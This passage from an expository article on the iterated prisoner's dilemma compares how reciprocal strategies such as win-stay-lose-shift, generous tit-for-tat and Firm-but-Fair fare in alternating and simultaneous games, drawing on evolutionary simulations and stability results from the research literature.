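Sigmund and Nowak compared how rules based on each player's last move evolve in the two games. A form of WSLS frequently won when players moved simultaneously, but the trend was towards GTFT when they alternated. Frean published similar work in the same year, in *The prisoner's dilemma without synchrony*. According to Park and colleagues, evolution in both sets of simulations often led to rules that randomise only after mutual defection. These rules are closer to Firm-but-Fair than to GTFT, which also randomises after being exploited.

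Sigmund and Nowak add that WSLS can succeed in the alternating game only if players remember more than the last encounter. One extra move of memory could help. If B ignores A's newest move and applies WSLS to the previous round, both players base their decisions on the same pair of moves, and they recover from a slip as they would in the simultaneous game. To do this, B has to remember A's last two moves, and the players have to agree on who starts each round.

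Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a deterministic version of Firm-but-Fair, which they call Forgiver. They considered all 26 distinct rules for a machine with one or two internal states, where the state determines the next move and only the partner's moves can change the state. Because Forgiver's state does not respond to its own mistakes, it answers the partner's retaliation with one more defection, so a pair of Forgivers needs three defections to recover instead of two. In 100-round games with a 5 per cent error rate, where perfect cooperation would earn 200 points, two Forgivers earned 174.8 points each, compared with 106.5 each for two WSLS players and 104.5 each for two TFT players.

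They then started populations from many random mixtures of the 26 rules and let the more successful rules spread. In 77 per cent of cases, the population settled on a cooperative mixture that was 83 per cent Forgiver. Grim took over in 18 per cent and ALLD in 5 per cent. The outcome depended strongly on b, the benefit of cooperation. With b = 2, Grim won 52 per cent of the time and the Forgiver mixture 33 per cent, while with b = 5 the mixture won 93 per cent. Forgiver never made up the whole population, because TFT and rules that behave like ALLC could also invade it.

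### Why a player needs to remember only the partner's move

Park and colleagues replaced much of this simulation with proof. Suppose that B follows a memory-one rule and A is about to move. B's reply will depend only on B's own last move and the move A is about to make, because A's previous move will have dropped out of B's memory. A's best choice therefore depends only on what B did last, so A can do as well as possible with a reactive rule. This argument fails in the simultaneous game, because B has not yet responded to A's last move when A has to choose again.

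William Press and Freeman Dyson had already shown that in the simultaneous game, a player gains nothing by having a longer memory than a memory-one opponent. Park and colleagues also show that in the alternating game, a player can have a shorter memory than the opponent without losing anything, because any memory-one player can switch to a suitable reactive rule without changing either side's payoff. The new rule's chance of cooperating after the partner's C is the average of the old chances after CC and DC, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. Its chance of cooperating after the partner's D is calculated the same way from the old chances after CD and DD.

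They also show that A need not consider reactive rules that randomise. That leaves four rules: ALLC, ALLD, TFT and anti-TFT, which does the opposite of the partner's last move. If none of these earns more against a rule than the rule earns against itself, the rule is a Nash equilibrium. This test makes it possible to find every memory-one equilibrium of the alternating game.

### Which rules sustain cooperation without mistakes

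Write p(CD) for a rule's chance of cooperating after the player cooperated and the partner defected, and similarly for the other outcomes. Without mistakes, a memory-one rule cooperates fully with itself and is an equilibrium exactly when:

p(CC) = 1

p(CD) ≤ 1 − p(DD) · c/(b − c)

p(CD) ≤ 1 − p(DC) · c/b

A rule that satisfies the first inequality deters ALLD. If the rule cooperates with ALLD in a share x of rounds, then x = p(CD)x + p(DD)(1 − x), so x = p(DD)/(1 − p(CD) + p(DD)). ALLD earns bx, and the inequality follows from requiring bx ≤ b − c. The same calculation gives the second inequality for anti-TFT, which also loses c whenever the rule has just defected.

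TFT and Grim meet these conditions whenever b exceeds c, provided they open with cooperation. WSLS and Firm-but-Fair meet them when b is at least 2c, and GTFT when it forgives with probability at most 1 − c/b. Other researchers had found the same conditions for the simultaneous game. So without mistakes, the order of moves makes no difference to which memory-one rules can sustain cooperation in very long games.

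### Why mistakes force a rule to randomise

Because of mistakes, players sometimes have to act after a defection, so a rule must be the best reply to itself then too. Suppose mistakes are rare and B has just cooperated. A can cooperate at cost c and keep B cooperating, or defect for free, after which B cooperates only with probability p(CD). Cooperating is better if c is less than b(1 − p(CD)). A's own last move doesn't affect this comparison, so the rule must cooperate after DC as well as after CC. This excludes WSLS, which defects after DC.

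Now suppose B has just defected. If A cooperates, A loses c and B returns to cooperation, because p(DC) is 1. If A defects, B still cooperates with probability p(DD).

Under Firm-but-Fair, p(DD) is 1, so B will cooperate anyway and A has no reason to pay. In the trace above, A would save c by defecting a second time after its slip, and B's moves would stay the same. A TFT player does this, and in Zagorsky and colleagues' simulations TFT earned 178.1 points against Forgiver, more than Forgiver earned against itself. Under TFT, p(DD) is 0. Paying c is then the only way to bring B back, so ALLC does better than TFT. A deterministic rule always leaves A with a better reply of one kind or the other. Only a rule that makes paying and not paying equally good avoids this, which requires c = b(1 − p(DD)), or:

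p(DD) = 1 − c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, a player must therefore cooperate two times in three after mutual defection. The exact conditions, for any error rate ε, are:

p(CC) = p(DC) = 1

p(CD) ≤ 1 − c / ((1 − 2ε)b)

p(DD) = [(1 − 2ε)(b + εc·p(CD)) − c] / [(1 − 2ε)(b + εc)]

At an error rate of 2 per cent, p(DD) has to be about 0.65, while p(CD) can be anything from 0 to 0.65. Mistakes shrink the set of cooperative equilibria from a three-dimensional region to a line. GTFT is at one end of the line and is equally forgiving after CD and after DD. The strategy at the other end, which Park and colleagues call Stochastic Firm-but-Fair, never cooperates right after being exploited but does so with the required probability after mutual defection. The line exists only if ε is below ½(1 − c/b), the same limit beyond which cooperating with TFT is no longer worthwhile in a very long donation game.

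GTFT recovers from mistakes with fewer defections, but Stochastic Firm-but-Fair is safer if some partners defect whatever the other player does. When mistakes are very rare, a mistaken defection between two GTFT players leads to 1.5 defections on average, including the mistake, compared with 2.5 between two Stochastic Firm-but-Fair players. But GTFT cooperates with ALLD two thirds of the time, so ALLD earns 2 points a round, as much as a steady cooperator. Stochastic Firm-but-Fair cooperates with ALLD 40 per cent of the time, so ALLD earns only 1.2.

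The randomising that makes these rules equilibria also prevents them from being evolutionarily stable. Because a partner does equally well whatever it does after a defection, any newcomer that always reciprocates cooperation earns as much against the established rule as established players earn against one another. ALLC and TFT can therefore both gain users by chance. When two different rules on the line meet, each earns as much against the other as the other earns against itself, so neither is evolutionarily stable by the classical definition. In the simultaneous game, mistakes can instead create stability by breaking the tie between WSLS and other cooperative rules. WSLS is evolutionarily stable there if mistakes are rare and b is more than 2c.

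### How much cooperation evolves

This difference in stability affected cooperation less than one might expect. Park and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players, all defectors at first, who copied more successful players while new memory-one rules occasionally appeared at random. Without mistakes, the two games produced almost the same amount of cooperation. At an error rate of 2 per cent, players who took turns cooperated less, and the gap was widest for intermediate benefits and error rates. As the theory predicted, the cooperative players that evolved almost always returned a partner's cooperation and cooperated about two times in three after mutual defection.

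In a finite population, even a stable rule is eventually replaced by chance, so the total amount of cooperation also depends on how quickly cooperative rules come back. Park and colleagues attribute the often small gap to this. Their results held for games averaging 25 rounds, and further simulations suggested that they also hold for games averaging as few as about ten. In shorter games, cooperation was unlikely to evolve.

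They also simulated the 65,536 deterministic rules that depend on each player's last two moves. In the simultaneous game, many of these rules were evolutionarily stable, including several very cooperative ones. In the alternating game, only ALLD was stable over a wide range of conditions, yet the two games again produced nearly equal rates of cooperation.

Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, study what happens if rules change only in small steps. Adaptive dynamics assumes that everyone uses the same rule and that the rule shifts gradually in whatever direction would raise a slightly different player's payoff. For memory-one rules in the alternating game, they found two quantities that stay constant throughout:

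(1 − p(CC))² + p(DC)² and (1 − p(CD))² + p(DD)²

These two quantities limit where a population can go. A population that starts by cooperating at random, with all four probabilities at 1/2, has a value of 1/2 for both. If it reaches p(CC) = 1, its p(DC) must be √½, or about 0.71. It therefore cannot move in small steps to a rule that always returns a partner's cooperation, which the equilibria with mistakes require. It also cannot reach WSLS, Firm-but-Fair or TFT this way. The result is for a model without added errors. It does not restrict populations in which quite different rules can appear, as they did in Park and colleagues' simulations.

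Balabanova and colleagues also found the points where the population has no tendency to change and all four probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. At these points, the rule gives the partner the same payoff whatever the partner does. In numerical checks, none of the points attracted the population from all sides. The researchers conjecture that the alternating and simultaneous games will become more alike as memory grows, because the partner's latest move will be a smaller part of what each player knows.

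### An experiment with human players

In *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wedekind and Milinski (1996) had people play both games. According to Frozen Evolution's textbook page *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*, the participants were 58 first-year biology students at the University of Bern who played for money and did not know the theory. They differed most clearly in what they did after defecting against a partner who had cooperated. One group almost always cooperated next, as GTFT would, while the other, about twice as large, almost always defected again, as WSLS would.

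Cooperation dominated in both games. About 70 per cent of the players were Pavlovian, meaning they followed something like WSLS, and 30 per cent resembled GTFT. The Pavlovian players appeared to earn more when moves were simultaneous, and the GTFT-like players when moves alternated. But players kept to the same type of rule in both games, so most used the type that earned less when they took turns. These results support the theory about which rule earns more in each game, but not the idea that people adopt the rule that suits the game.

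The Pavlovian players also did better than WSLS should, losing less to defectors and exploiting cooperators more readily. Frozen Evolution attributes this to their using information from several earlier rounds. This is consistent with Sigmund and Nowak's conclusion that WSLS needs a longer memory when players alternate, but it makes these players a poor test of the memory-one rule. The 30 per cent are also hard to classify precisely, because GTFT and Firm-but-Fair both cooperate after DC, the response that best separated the two groups of players. Distinguishing GTFT from Firm-but-Fair would require looking at what players did right after a partner exploited them.

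### Which exchanges take which form

A game is simultaneous if the players choose without knowing each other's latest move, even if they act at different times. In *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma*, Neill uses the example of two friends who exchange presents. At Christmas, neither knows what the other has bought, so the game is simultaneous. Their birthdays fall on different dates, so each knows what the other gave last, and the game is alternating. Most favours, such as lending money or looking after a neighbour's children, are also alternating. Similarly, vampire bats that have fed well give blood to hungry companions and may need the same help on another night.

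Researchers disagree about how to classify some cases. Stickleback fish approach a predator in pairs to inspect it, and either fish can hang back and leave the other with more of the risk. Neill calls this the clearest example of a simultaneous game, while Park and colleagues list it among the alternating ones. The fish advance in short, halting moves, so the classification depends on whether each can see the other's latest move before making its own.

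Animals can take turns at a task even when the game is not an alternating one. Young male dwarf mongooses take turns watching for predators, but several could volunteer at once, and a second guard in the same place adds little. Neill treats this as a separate game in which the choices are simultaneous and T + S exceeds 2R, so the pair does best when one animal guards while the other is safe. The players then have to agree on whose turn it is, a problem that does not arise in the alternating game.

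Real favours also rarely alternate strictly, since one friend may need help several times in a row. Park and colleagues modelled this by letting chance decide who moves next. The cooperative rules that evolved again resembled GTFT and Stochastic Firm-but-Fair, but cooperation was most likely to evolve when the players alternated strictly.

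## Which rule wins as its rivals become common or rare

Imhof and colleagues calculated the payoffs for every pairing of ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS in a very long game in which both players move at the same time and sometimes make mistakes. With Axelrod's payoffs, each of the four rules earns the highest payoff in some population.

### The payoff table with mistakes

Each entry is the payoff without mistakes plus a correction proportional to the error rate ε. ALLC, for example, earns R − ε(3R − T − 2S) a round against TFT. When ALLC defects by mistake, it earns T instead of R, then S instead of R as TFT retaliates. When TFT defects by mistake, ALLC earns S instead of R once. Together, the two mistakes lower ALLC's total payoff by 3R − T − 2S, which is 4 points with Axelrod's payoffs. Imhof and colleagues leave out terms in ε², which are tiny when mistakes are rare.

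The table gives each rule's points a round with Axelrod's payoffs and an error rate of 1 per cent.

| Rule | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Against WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 2.99 | 0.04 | 2.96 | 1.515 |
| ALLD | 4.94 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 2.985 |
| TFT | 3.01 | 1.02 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| WSLS | 3.965 | 0.535 | 2.25 | 2.95 |

Each column shows which newcomers can enter a population that uses a single rule. ALLC can easily enter a TFT population. A lone WSLS player ties with the TFT players, but WSLS players earn 2.95 from one another, so they outscore TFT as soon as they begin to meet. ALLD can enter a WSLS population, though its advantage is only 0.035 points a round. The other three rules can all enter an ALLC population.

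Only a population of ALLD players keeps out every lone newcomer, and a lone TFT player scores just 0.01 points a round less than they do. A few TFT players make up that difference by playing one another.

### How the leader changes with the mix

The next table averages these payoffs over five populations. A rule missing from a population gets the score that a single newcomer using it would earn.

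| Population | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | WSLS | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter each | 1.88 | 2.51 | 2.13 | 2.43 | ALLD |
| 70% ALLD, 30% TFT | 0.92 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.05 | TFT |
| 10% ALLD, 90% TFT | 2.67 | 1.07 | 2.13 | 2.08 | ALLC |
| Half TFT, half WSLS | 2.24 | 2.03 | 2.25 | 2.60 | WSLS |
| All WSLS | 1.52 | 2.99 | 2.25 | 2.95 | ALLD |

TFT leads only while defectors are common. A TFT player earns 0.98 more from each defector than a player that always cooperates (ALLC), and 0.71 less from each TFT player. In a population of TFT and ALLD, an ALLC newcomer therefore outscores TFT once defectors make up less than 42 per cent.

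WSLS needs a few retaliators to resist ALLD. ALLD outscores WSLS in a pure WSLS population, but it earns 1.18 less than WSLS from every TFT player it meets. If TFT makes up 3 per cent of a population that otherwise uses WSLS, a lone ALLD player scores less than the WSLS players.

### Which rule a large population settles on

To find which rule lasts, Imhof and colleagues added mutation to the Moran process. Mutations are rare enough that each new rule takes over or dies out before the next appears, so nearly everyone uses the same rule almost all the time. They call a rule selected if the share of time in which nearly everyone uses it approaches 100 per cent as the population grows. Their main results are for the donation game.

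| Rules available | Selected rule |
|---|---|
| ALLD, TFT | TFT whenever b exceeds c |
| ALLC, ALLD, TFT | ALLD |
| ALLD, WSLS | WSLS if b/c is above 3 and selection is weak enough, ALLD if b/c is below 3 |
| ALLC, ALLD, WSLS | the same |
| ALLC, ALLD, TFT, WSLS | WSLS if b/c is above 2, ALLD if it is below 2 |

In the first case, both rules resist a lone newcomer, but TFT is much harder to displace. With b = 3, c = 1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, TFT outscores ALLD once about 1 per cent of the population uses it. In a population of 10,000, TFT has to reach about 100 users by luck before selection favours it, while ALLD would have to reach about 9,900.

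When ALLC is added, the population moves easily from TFT to ALLC, because ALLC players earn almost twice as much from TFT players as TFT players earn from one another. Defectors then replace ALLC just as easily. Getting from ALLD back to TFT still depends on chance, and its probability shrinks exponentially as the population grows. The population therefore spends nearly all its time at ALLD, even though ALLD would lose a direct contest with TFT.

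In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found the opposite result with the same three rules. A finite population can cycle through all three and still spend almost all its time at TFT. Unlike theirs, the later model has endless games and mistakes, which give ALLC its large advantage over TFT.

The threshold of 3 for WSLS comes from its contest with ALLD. Suppose WSLS has a share x of the population and mistakes are very rare. WSLS players earn b − c from one another and lose c/2 a round to defectors, while defectors earn b/2 from WSLS players and nothing from one another. The two rules break even when:

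(b − c)x − (c/2)(1 − x) = (b/2)x, so x = c/(b − c)

At b/c = 3, WSLS breaks even when it makes up half the population. Above that ratio it needs less than half, so it is risk-dominant. Under strong selection the threshold rises to about 3.6. Adding ALLC does not change the threshold of 3, because WSLS exploits unconditional cooperators and so prevents them from invading.

When TFT is also available, it displaces ALLD, so WSLS does not have to. WSLS or ALLC then displaces TFT, and WSLS can also displace ALLC. Once established, WSLS only has to keep defectors out, which requires b/c above 2. TFT is never selected in this four-rule system, but without it WSLS would need b/c above 3.

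In other prisoner's dilemmas, WSLS again needs 2R to exceed T + P. With Axelrod's payoffs the two are equal, so the outcome depends on how mistakes affect payoffs, and this favours ALLD, which outscores WSLS in every mixture of the two. A large population would settle on ALLD, because it can leave ALLC, TFT and WSLS easily but can leave ALLD only by chance. If T were 4.5 instead of 5, it would settle on WSLS.

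### Adding a generous rule

Imhof and colleagues could not prove comparable results with GTFT included, so they calculated each rule's share of time numerically for a population of 10,000. The table gives the leading rules' shares for different probabilities of forgiveness q.

| b/c | Without GTFT | GTFT with q = 1/10 | GTFT with q = 1/3 | GTFT with q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | ALLD 97% | GTFT 63%, ALLD 36% | ALLD 95%, GTFT 4% | ALLD 98%, GTFT 1% |
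| 2 | ALLD 92%, WSLS 6% | GTFT 67%, ALLD 30% | GTFT 49%, ALLD 46% | ALLD 89%, GTFT 6% |
| 2.5 | WSLS 97% | WSLS 94%, GTFT 2% | WSLS 93%, GTFT 5% | WSLS 96%, GTFT 2% |
| 3 | WSLS 100% | WSLS 100% | WSLS 100% | WSLS 100% |

GTFT leads only when b/c is 2 or less and it forgives less often than the safe limit, 1 − c/b. That limit is 1/3 when b/c is 1.5 and 1/2 when b/c is 2, and a GTFT that forgives at the limit almost disappears. A rule that forgives one defection in ten stays well below the limit in both cases, and it does best under the same conditions where the four-rule model predicts almost nothing but defection.

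At higher b/c ratios, WSLS replaces GTFT, but defectors do not. As long as GTFT forgives less often than the limit, always cooperating scores highest against it, so ALLC outscores GTFT in a GTFT population. ALLC has no such advantage in a WSLS population, and WSLS also keeps defectors out once b/c is above 2.

### Reactive rules and memory-one rules

Baek and colleagues compared whole classes of rules to find out how much memory a rule needs and whether randomising helps. They also used the Moran process with very rare mutations, for 100 players in a long donation game with an error rate of 1 per cent.

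The four deterministic reactive rules are ALLC, ALLD, TFT and anti-TFT. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.67 and moderate selection, the population was ALLD 62 per cent of the time and TFT 27 per cent. A lone TFT player had a 1.3 per cent chance of taking over from ALLD, slightly above the 1 per cent expected for a neutral mutant, but ALLC could then replace TFT. ALLD remained the most common rule at every cost of cooperation, under both weaker and stronger selection.

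Letting rules respond to a player's own last move as well gives sixteen deterministic rules, including WSLS and Grim.

| Rule | Share of time at b/c = 5 | Share of time at b/c = 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 26.0% | 7.8% |
| ALLD | 10.9% | 26.6% |
| Grim | 7.6% | 21.6% |
| TFT | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| ALLC | 2.3% | 0.5% |

If payoffs made no difference, each rule would have a 6.25 per cent share. TFT stays close to that in both columns, while WSLS and ALLD swap places. These shares are for moderate selection. When selection is strong and cooperators give up little by helping, WSLS can dominate the population almost all the time.

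When payoffs hardly affect copying, a simple formula predicts which rules will be more common than average. Let π(i, j) be what rule i earns from rule j. The score of rule i is the average over every rule j of:

π(i, i) + π(i, j) − π(j, i) − π(j, j)

A positive score means that selection favours the rule. For ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS in the donation game with very rare mistakes, the formula gives ALLD (4c − b)/4 and WSLS 3(b − c)/8, so WSLS comes first when b/c is above 2.2. TFT scores −(b − c)/8, which is negative in any donation game. Among all sixteen deterministic memory-one rules, Baek and colleagues find that WSLS overtakes ALLD at almost the same ratio, 2.18.

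They also applied this kind of calculation to rules that randomise. The table shows which cooperative rule weak selection favours most in each class, and the lowest b/c at which it does so.

| Class of rules | Cooperative rule favoured | Lowest b/c |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic reactive | none | none |
| Reactive with randomising | like GTFT | about 4 |
| Deterministic memory-one | WSLS | about 2.2 |
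| Memory-one with randomising | a variant of WSLS | about 2.2 |

Randomising helps reactive rules because it lets them forgive. It does not help memory-one rules when cooperation requires little sacrifice, because deterministic WSLS already recovers from mistakes. Many randomising mutants approximate WSLS but return to cooperation after mutual defection with probability below 1, so they take longer to recover.

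When b/c is a little too low for the WSLS variant, weak selection most favours a memory-one rule that cooperates only after the partner has exploited it. This rule fails the usual test of stability, because ALLD earns more in a population of such players than they do. It can still last because a mutant drawn at random from all possible memory-one rules is extremely unlikely to be exactly ALLD. Almost any other mutant earns only what it would earn among defectors, while the established players sometimes cooperate with one another after one makes a mistake. Whether a rule lasts therefore depends partly on how likely the rivals that could beat it are to appear.

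### When mutations are common

Assuming that mutation is very rare rules out most of the mixed populations compared earlier. When a defector appears in a WSLS population, no third rule is present, so it never meets the few TFT players who would hold it back. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, point out that the mutation rates inferred from experiments with people are far too high for this approximation.

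In simulations of 100 players using randomising reactive rules in the donation game, there was little cooperation at b/c below 2 when mutation was very rare. When each player had a 1 per cent chance of trying a random rule at each update, cooperation was common even below that ratio. Cooperation was highest at mutation rates of 1 to 3 per cent for reactive rules and 3 to 5 per cent for memory-one rules. Above these ranges it fell, because too many players were choosing at random.

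The cause is easier to see in a version with only ALLC, ALLD and a GTFT that forgives one defection in ten. At b/c of about 1.4, nearly everyone defected nearly all the time if the mutation rate was 0.4 per cent or lower. At rates between about 2.5 and 6 per cent, most players used GTFT and about 90 per cent of moves were cooperative. Frequent mutation kept introducing GTFT players, making them more likely to become numerous enough to outscore defectors. It also kept a few defectors in the population, so ALLC earned less than GTFT. Without defectors, ALLC and GTFT earned the same, because these simulations had no slips, and ALLC could spread by chance. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation was high whenever the mutation rate was low enough.

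The effect is stronger in larger populations. Nowak simulated 1,000 players with memory-one rules at b/c of about 1.05, where cooperation brings little net benefit. Under strong selection, the population was highly cooperative more than 90 per cent of the time at mutation rates between 0.03 and 4 per cent. The thresholds of 2 and 3 for WSLS therefore apply to populations in which new rules arise very rarely, not to reciprocity in general.

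The results also depend on how mutation produces new rules. In Nowak's simulations, each of a new rule's four probabilities had a one-in-three chance of being almost 0 and a one-in-three chance of being almost 1. Drawing them uniformly between 0 and 1 greatly reduced the payoffs that populations reached, as did allowing only the sixteen nearly deterministic rules. Nowak also cites *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, which found less cooperation when a mutation could change only part of a rule than when it could produce any rule.

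### Shorter games and longer menus

ALLC has a large advantage over TFT only in very long games, where errors eventually reduce cooperation between TFT players to one half. In ten-round games with Axelrod's payoffs and an error rate of 1 per cent, two TFT players earn 2.94 points a round each and ALLC earns 2.96 against TFT. The advantage is therefore about 0.02 points, compared with 0.71 in very long games. In a population of TFT and ALLD, TFT then stays ahead of ALLC if defectors make up at least about 2 per cent, compared with 42 per cent in very long games. Results from endless games therefore exaggerate how quickly ALLC would displace TFT in short ones. Nowak also tested finite games and found essentially the same results, but those games averaged 1,000 rounds.

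The rules a model includes can change the outcome as much as the payoffs can. García and Traulsen object to models with only ALLC, ALLD and TFT because two of the three cooperate with cooperators and only one always defects. When payoffs have little effect on copying, this imbalance alone makes cooperative behaviour more common. In populations without slips, they found that the three-rule set modestly but noticeably overstated cooperation compared with larger sets. A rule that cooperates once and then always defects, which few modellers would think to include, could be about as common as ALLD.

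Adding more rules can reduce or increase cooperation. In Imhof and colleagues' calculations, adding ALLC to TFT and ALLD leads to defection, while adding a slightly forgiving GTFT to their four rules at b/c = 1.5 cuts ALLD's share from 97 to 36 per cent. García and Traulsen recommend starting with every rule that uses the same information, such as the partner's last move, and using the simulation to find which ones matter. For rules with longer memories, there are soon too many possibilities to include them all.

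## How a successful rule changes the population around it

A rule that scores well gains users, while the rules it plays against lose them. If it scored well because of those rules, it may do worse as they disappear.

### Running out of victims

Axelrod simulated this process with the 63 rules from his second tournament. All started with equal shares of the population, and in each generation a rule's share grew or shrank in proportion to its average score against the current mix. No new rules could appear. The lowest-ranked entries had died out by about generation 200. Until then, Harrington's exploitative program had grown along with the leaders. It had come eighth in the tournament and was the only one of the top fifteen that was not nice. It had taken many of its points from weak entries, and after they died out it declined and disappeared too. TFT had the largest share after 1,000 generations.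 According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, this simulation was what first interested Sigmund in the prisoner's dilemma.

Three rules are enough to produce the same pattern. Suppose a population starts with 60 per cent ALLC, 20 per cent ALLD and 20 per cent TFT, and plays ten-round games with Axelrod's payoffs and no mistakes. Each rule's share changes as in Axelrod's simulation.

| Generation | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | ALLD's average score | TFT's average score |
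|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 34.8 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 23% | 60% | 17% | 20.0 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 2% | 77% | 22% | 11.5 | 13.9 |
| 15 | 0.4% | 43% | 56% | 12.4 | 20.9 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 3% | 97% | 14.0 | 29.4 |

ALLD scores 50 points against each unconditional cooperator (ALLC), so it spreads quickly at first. By generation 10 it has few cooperators left to exploit, and its score has fallen by two thirds. TFT loses ground early on, but it draws level in generation 7 and then takes over. ALLD would have won if TFT had fallen below its invasion threshold of 1/17 by the time the cooperators were nearly gone. The few remaining ALLC players stop declining once the defectors are nearly gone, because they then score almost as much as TFT.

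### Defectors, then TFT, then GTFT

In the simulation that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1992, players made mistakes and used 100 reactive rules with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. According to Discover, they first ran it with a random number generator that Nowak had written, and generous rules took over every time. Nowak then discovered that the generator was biased and had produced some rules, including TFT, too often. With the bias removed, the population always ended in defection, but adding TFT as 1 per cent of the starting population reversed the outcome.

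ALLD does well at first because most random rules respond only weakly to what their partner does, so defecting against them provokes little retaliation. It dominates for about 100 generations, while TFT survives in small numbers. Once the exploitable rules have nearly died out, TFT players gain enough from one another to outscore the defectors.

In a population made up almost entirely of defectors, generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) dies out much faster than tit-for-tat (TFT). With Axelrod's payoffs and an error rate of 1 per cent, defectors earn 1.03 points a round from one another and TFT earns 1.02 from them, so TFT's share of the population shrinks by about 1 per cent a generation. A GTFT that forgives one defection in three earns only 0.69, so its share shrinks by a third each generation. After ten generations, TFT would still have 91 per cent of its original share and GTFT 2 per cent.

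TFT's success then makes it vulnerable. As it spreads, it plays more often against other TFT players, and mistakes reduce its earnings in those games to 2.25 points a round. GTFT earns 2.92 against TFT. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, GTFT had replaced TFT by about generation 300. Sigmund compares TFT to a police force that makes cooperation possible and then dies out.

The simulation ended with GTFT because it included no further rules. Sigmund told Discover that this can happen only when the set of strategies is limited. If new rules can appear, ALLC can spread through a GTFT population by chance, because with these payoffs the two rules' scores never differ by more than about 0.013 points a round. ALLD earns 2.36 from GTFT and 4.94 from ALLC, so defectors can return once ALLC makes up about 24 per cent of the population.

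### Win-stay-lose-shift and chaotic oscillation

In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund extended their simulations to memory-one rules. As Sigmund describes it, the computer occasionally added a small group of players with a randomly chosen rule, and selection determined whether the group grew. The runs took very different paths but frequently led to a population dominated by win-stay-lose-shift.

Nowak and Sigmund attribute this partly to WSLS's ability to correct mistakes and partly to its exploitation of unconditional cooperators, which stops them from letting defectors back in, as they can in a GTFT population.

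Populations do not always settle on one rule. In *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory*, the shares of ALLC, ALLD and TFT keep oscillating in a model with mutation. Nowak and Sigmund reported in 1993 that a population with ten rules could change chaotically. These changes involve no chance, but tiny differences in the starting shares grow until the later composition is unpredictable.

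When the shares of competing rules change continuously over time, chaos requires at least four rules. With three rules, any two shares determine the third, and a system with only two free quantities can cycle but cannot become chaotic. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017) found chaos with three free quantities, the number in a population with four rules. In such a population, knowing which rule leads now is little help in predicting which will lead later.

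### Why no pure rule is stable without mistakes

Axelrod had argued that TFT would be evolutionarily stable if games were long enough. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) replied in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure rule (one that never randomises) can be evolutionarily stable. Two newcomers, tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) and suspicious TFT (STFT), illustrate the problem for TFT. STFT defects first and then copies its partner. The table gives expected scores with Axelrod's payoffs at δ = 0.9.

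| Rule | Against TFT | Against TF2T | Against STFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| TF2T | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| STFT | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

TFT retaliates against STFT's opening defection, and the two then take turns defecting. TF2T does not retaliate, so it and STFT both cooperate from the second round on. TF2T therefore earns more than TFT when a few STFT players are present, and the same when there are none. As long as mutation keeps supplying STFT players, TF2T gains on TFT. When TF2T becomes common, STFT starts to gain too, because it earns 32 against TF2T, while TF2T earns 30 against itself. If TFT died out, the other two rules would settle at about 89 per cent TF2T and 11 per cent STFT.

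Every pure rule has a similar weakness. Two players who use the same pure rule and make no mistakes always produce the same sequence of moves. Their scores don't depend on what the rule prescribes after any other sequence, so a variant that differs only in those prescriptions does equally well. A third rule can then produce one of those other sequences and give the variant an advantage.

Mistakes change this because they can produce any sequence of moves, so a variant's differences eventually affect its score. Boyd's reply, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), used this to show that when mistakes are always possible, a pure rule can be evolutionarily stable if it is the single best reply to itself after every possible history. ALLD meets this condition, and so does a modified version of TFT. Ordinary TFT does not, because a player whose partner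 defects by mistake would do better not to retaliate.

This stability may be weak when mistakes are rare. Contrite TFT, for example, retaliates after a partner's slip and earns T, whereas ALLC would earn R. With Axelrod's payoffs, this gives contrite TFT an advantage of 2 points per slip, or 0.02 points a round at an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.002 at 0.1 per cent. In a finite population, chance can easily outweigh such a small difference. Sigmund warns that ALLC can spread by chance among contrite TFT players and let defectors in. He adds that it is hard to predict which rules selection will favour because so many are stable in Boyd's sense.

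### Invasion in two steps

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes how populations leave an equilibrium when players make no mistakes. A neutral mutant, which scores exactly as well as the established rule, first spreads by chance. Its presence then gives a second mutant an advantage. The paper calls this an indirect invasion because the second mutant could not have invaded alone.

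A population can move from cooperation to defection by shifting from TFT to ALLC and then to ALLD. With Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.9, TFT and ALLC each earn 30 per game against themselves or each other. A defector earns 14 against TFT and 50 against ALLC, so it outscores both strategies once ALLC exceeds 44 per cent of the population.

Cooperation can return through STFT, which always defects in a population of ALLD and STFT and so earns the same as ALLD. As an example of the second mutant, García and van Veelen use a rule that cooperates twice before copying its partner. STFT copies the first cooperative move while the new rule makes its second, so both cooperate from then on. The new rule earns 27 from STFT and 8.1 from ALLD, while STFT and ALLD earn 10 from one another, so it spreads once STFT exceeds about 10 per cent of the population. In this example, starting cooperation requires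 a much smaller random change in the population than undermining it does, although other mutants would give other thresholds.

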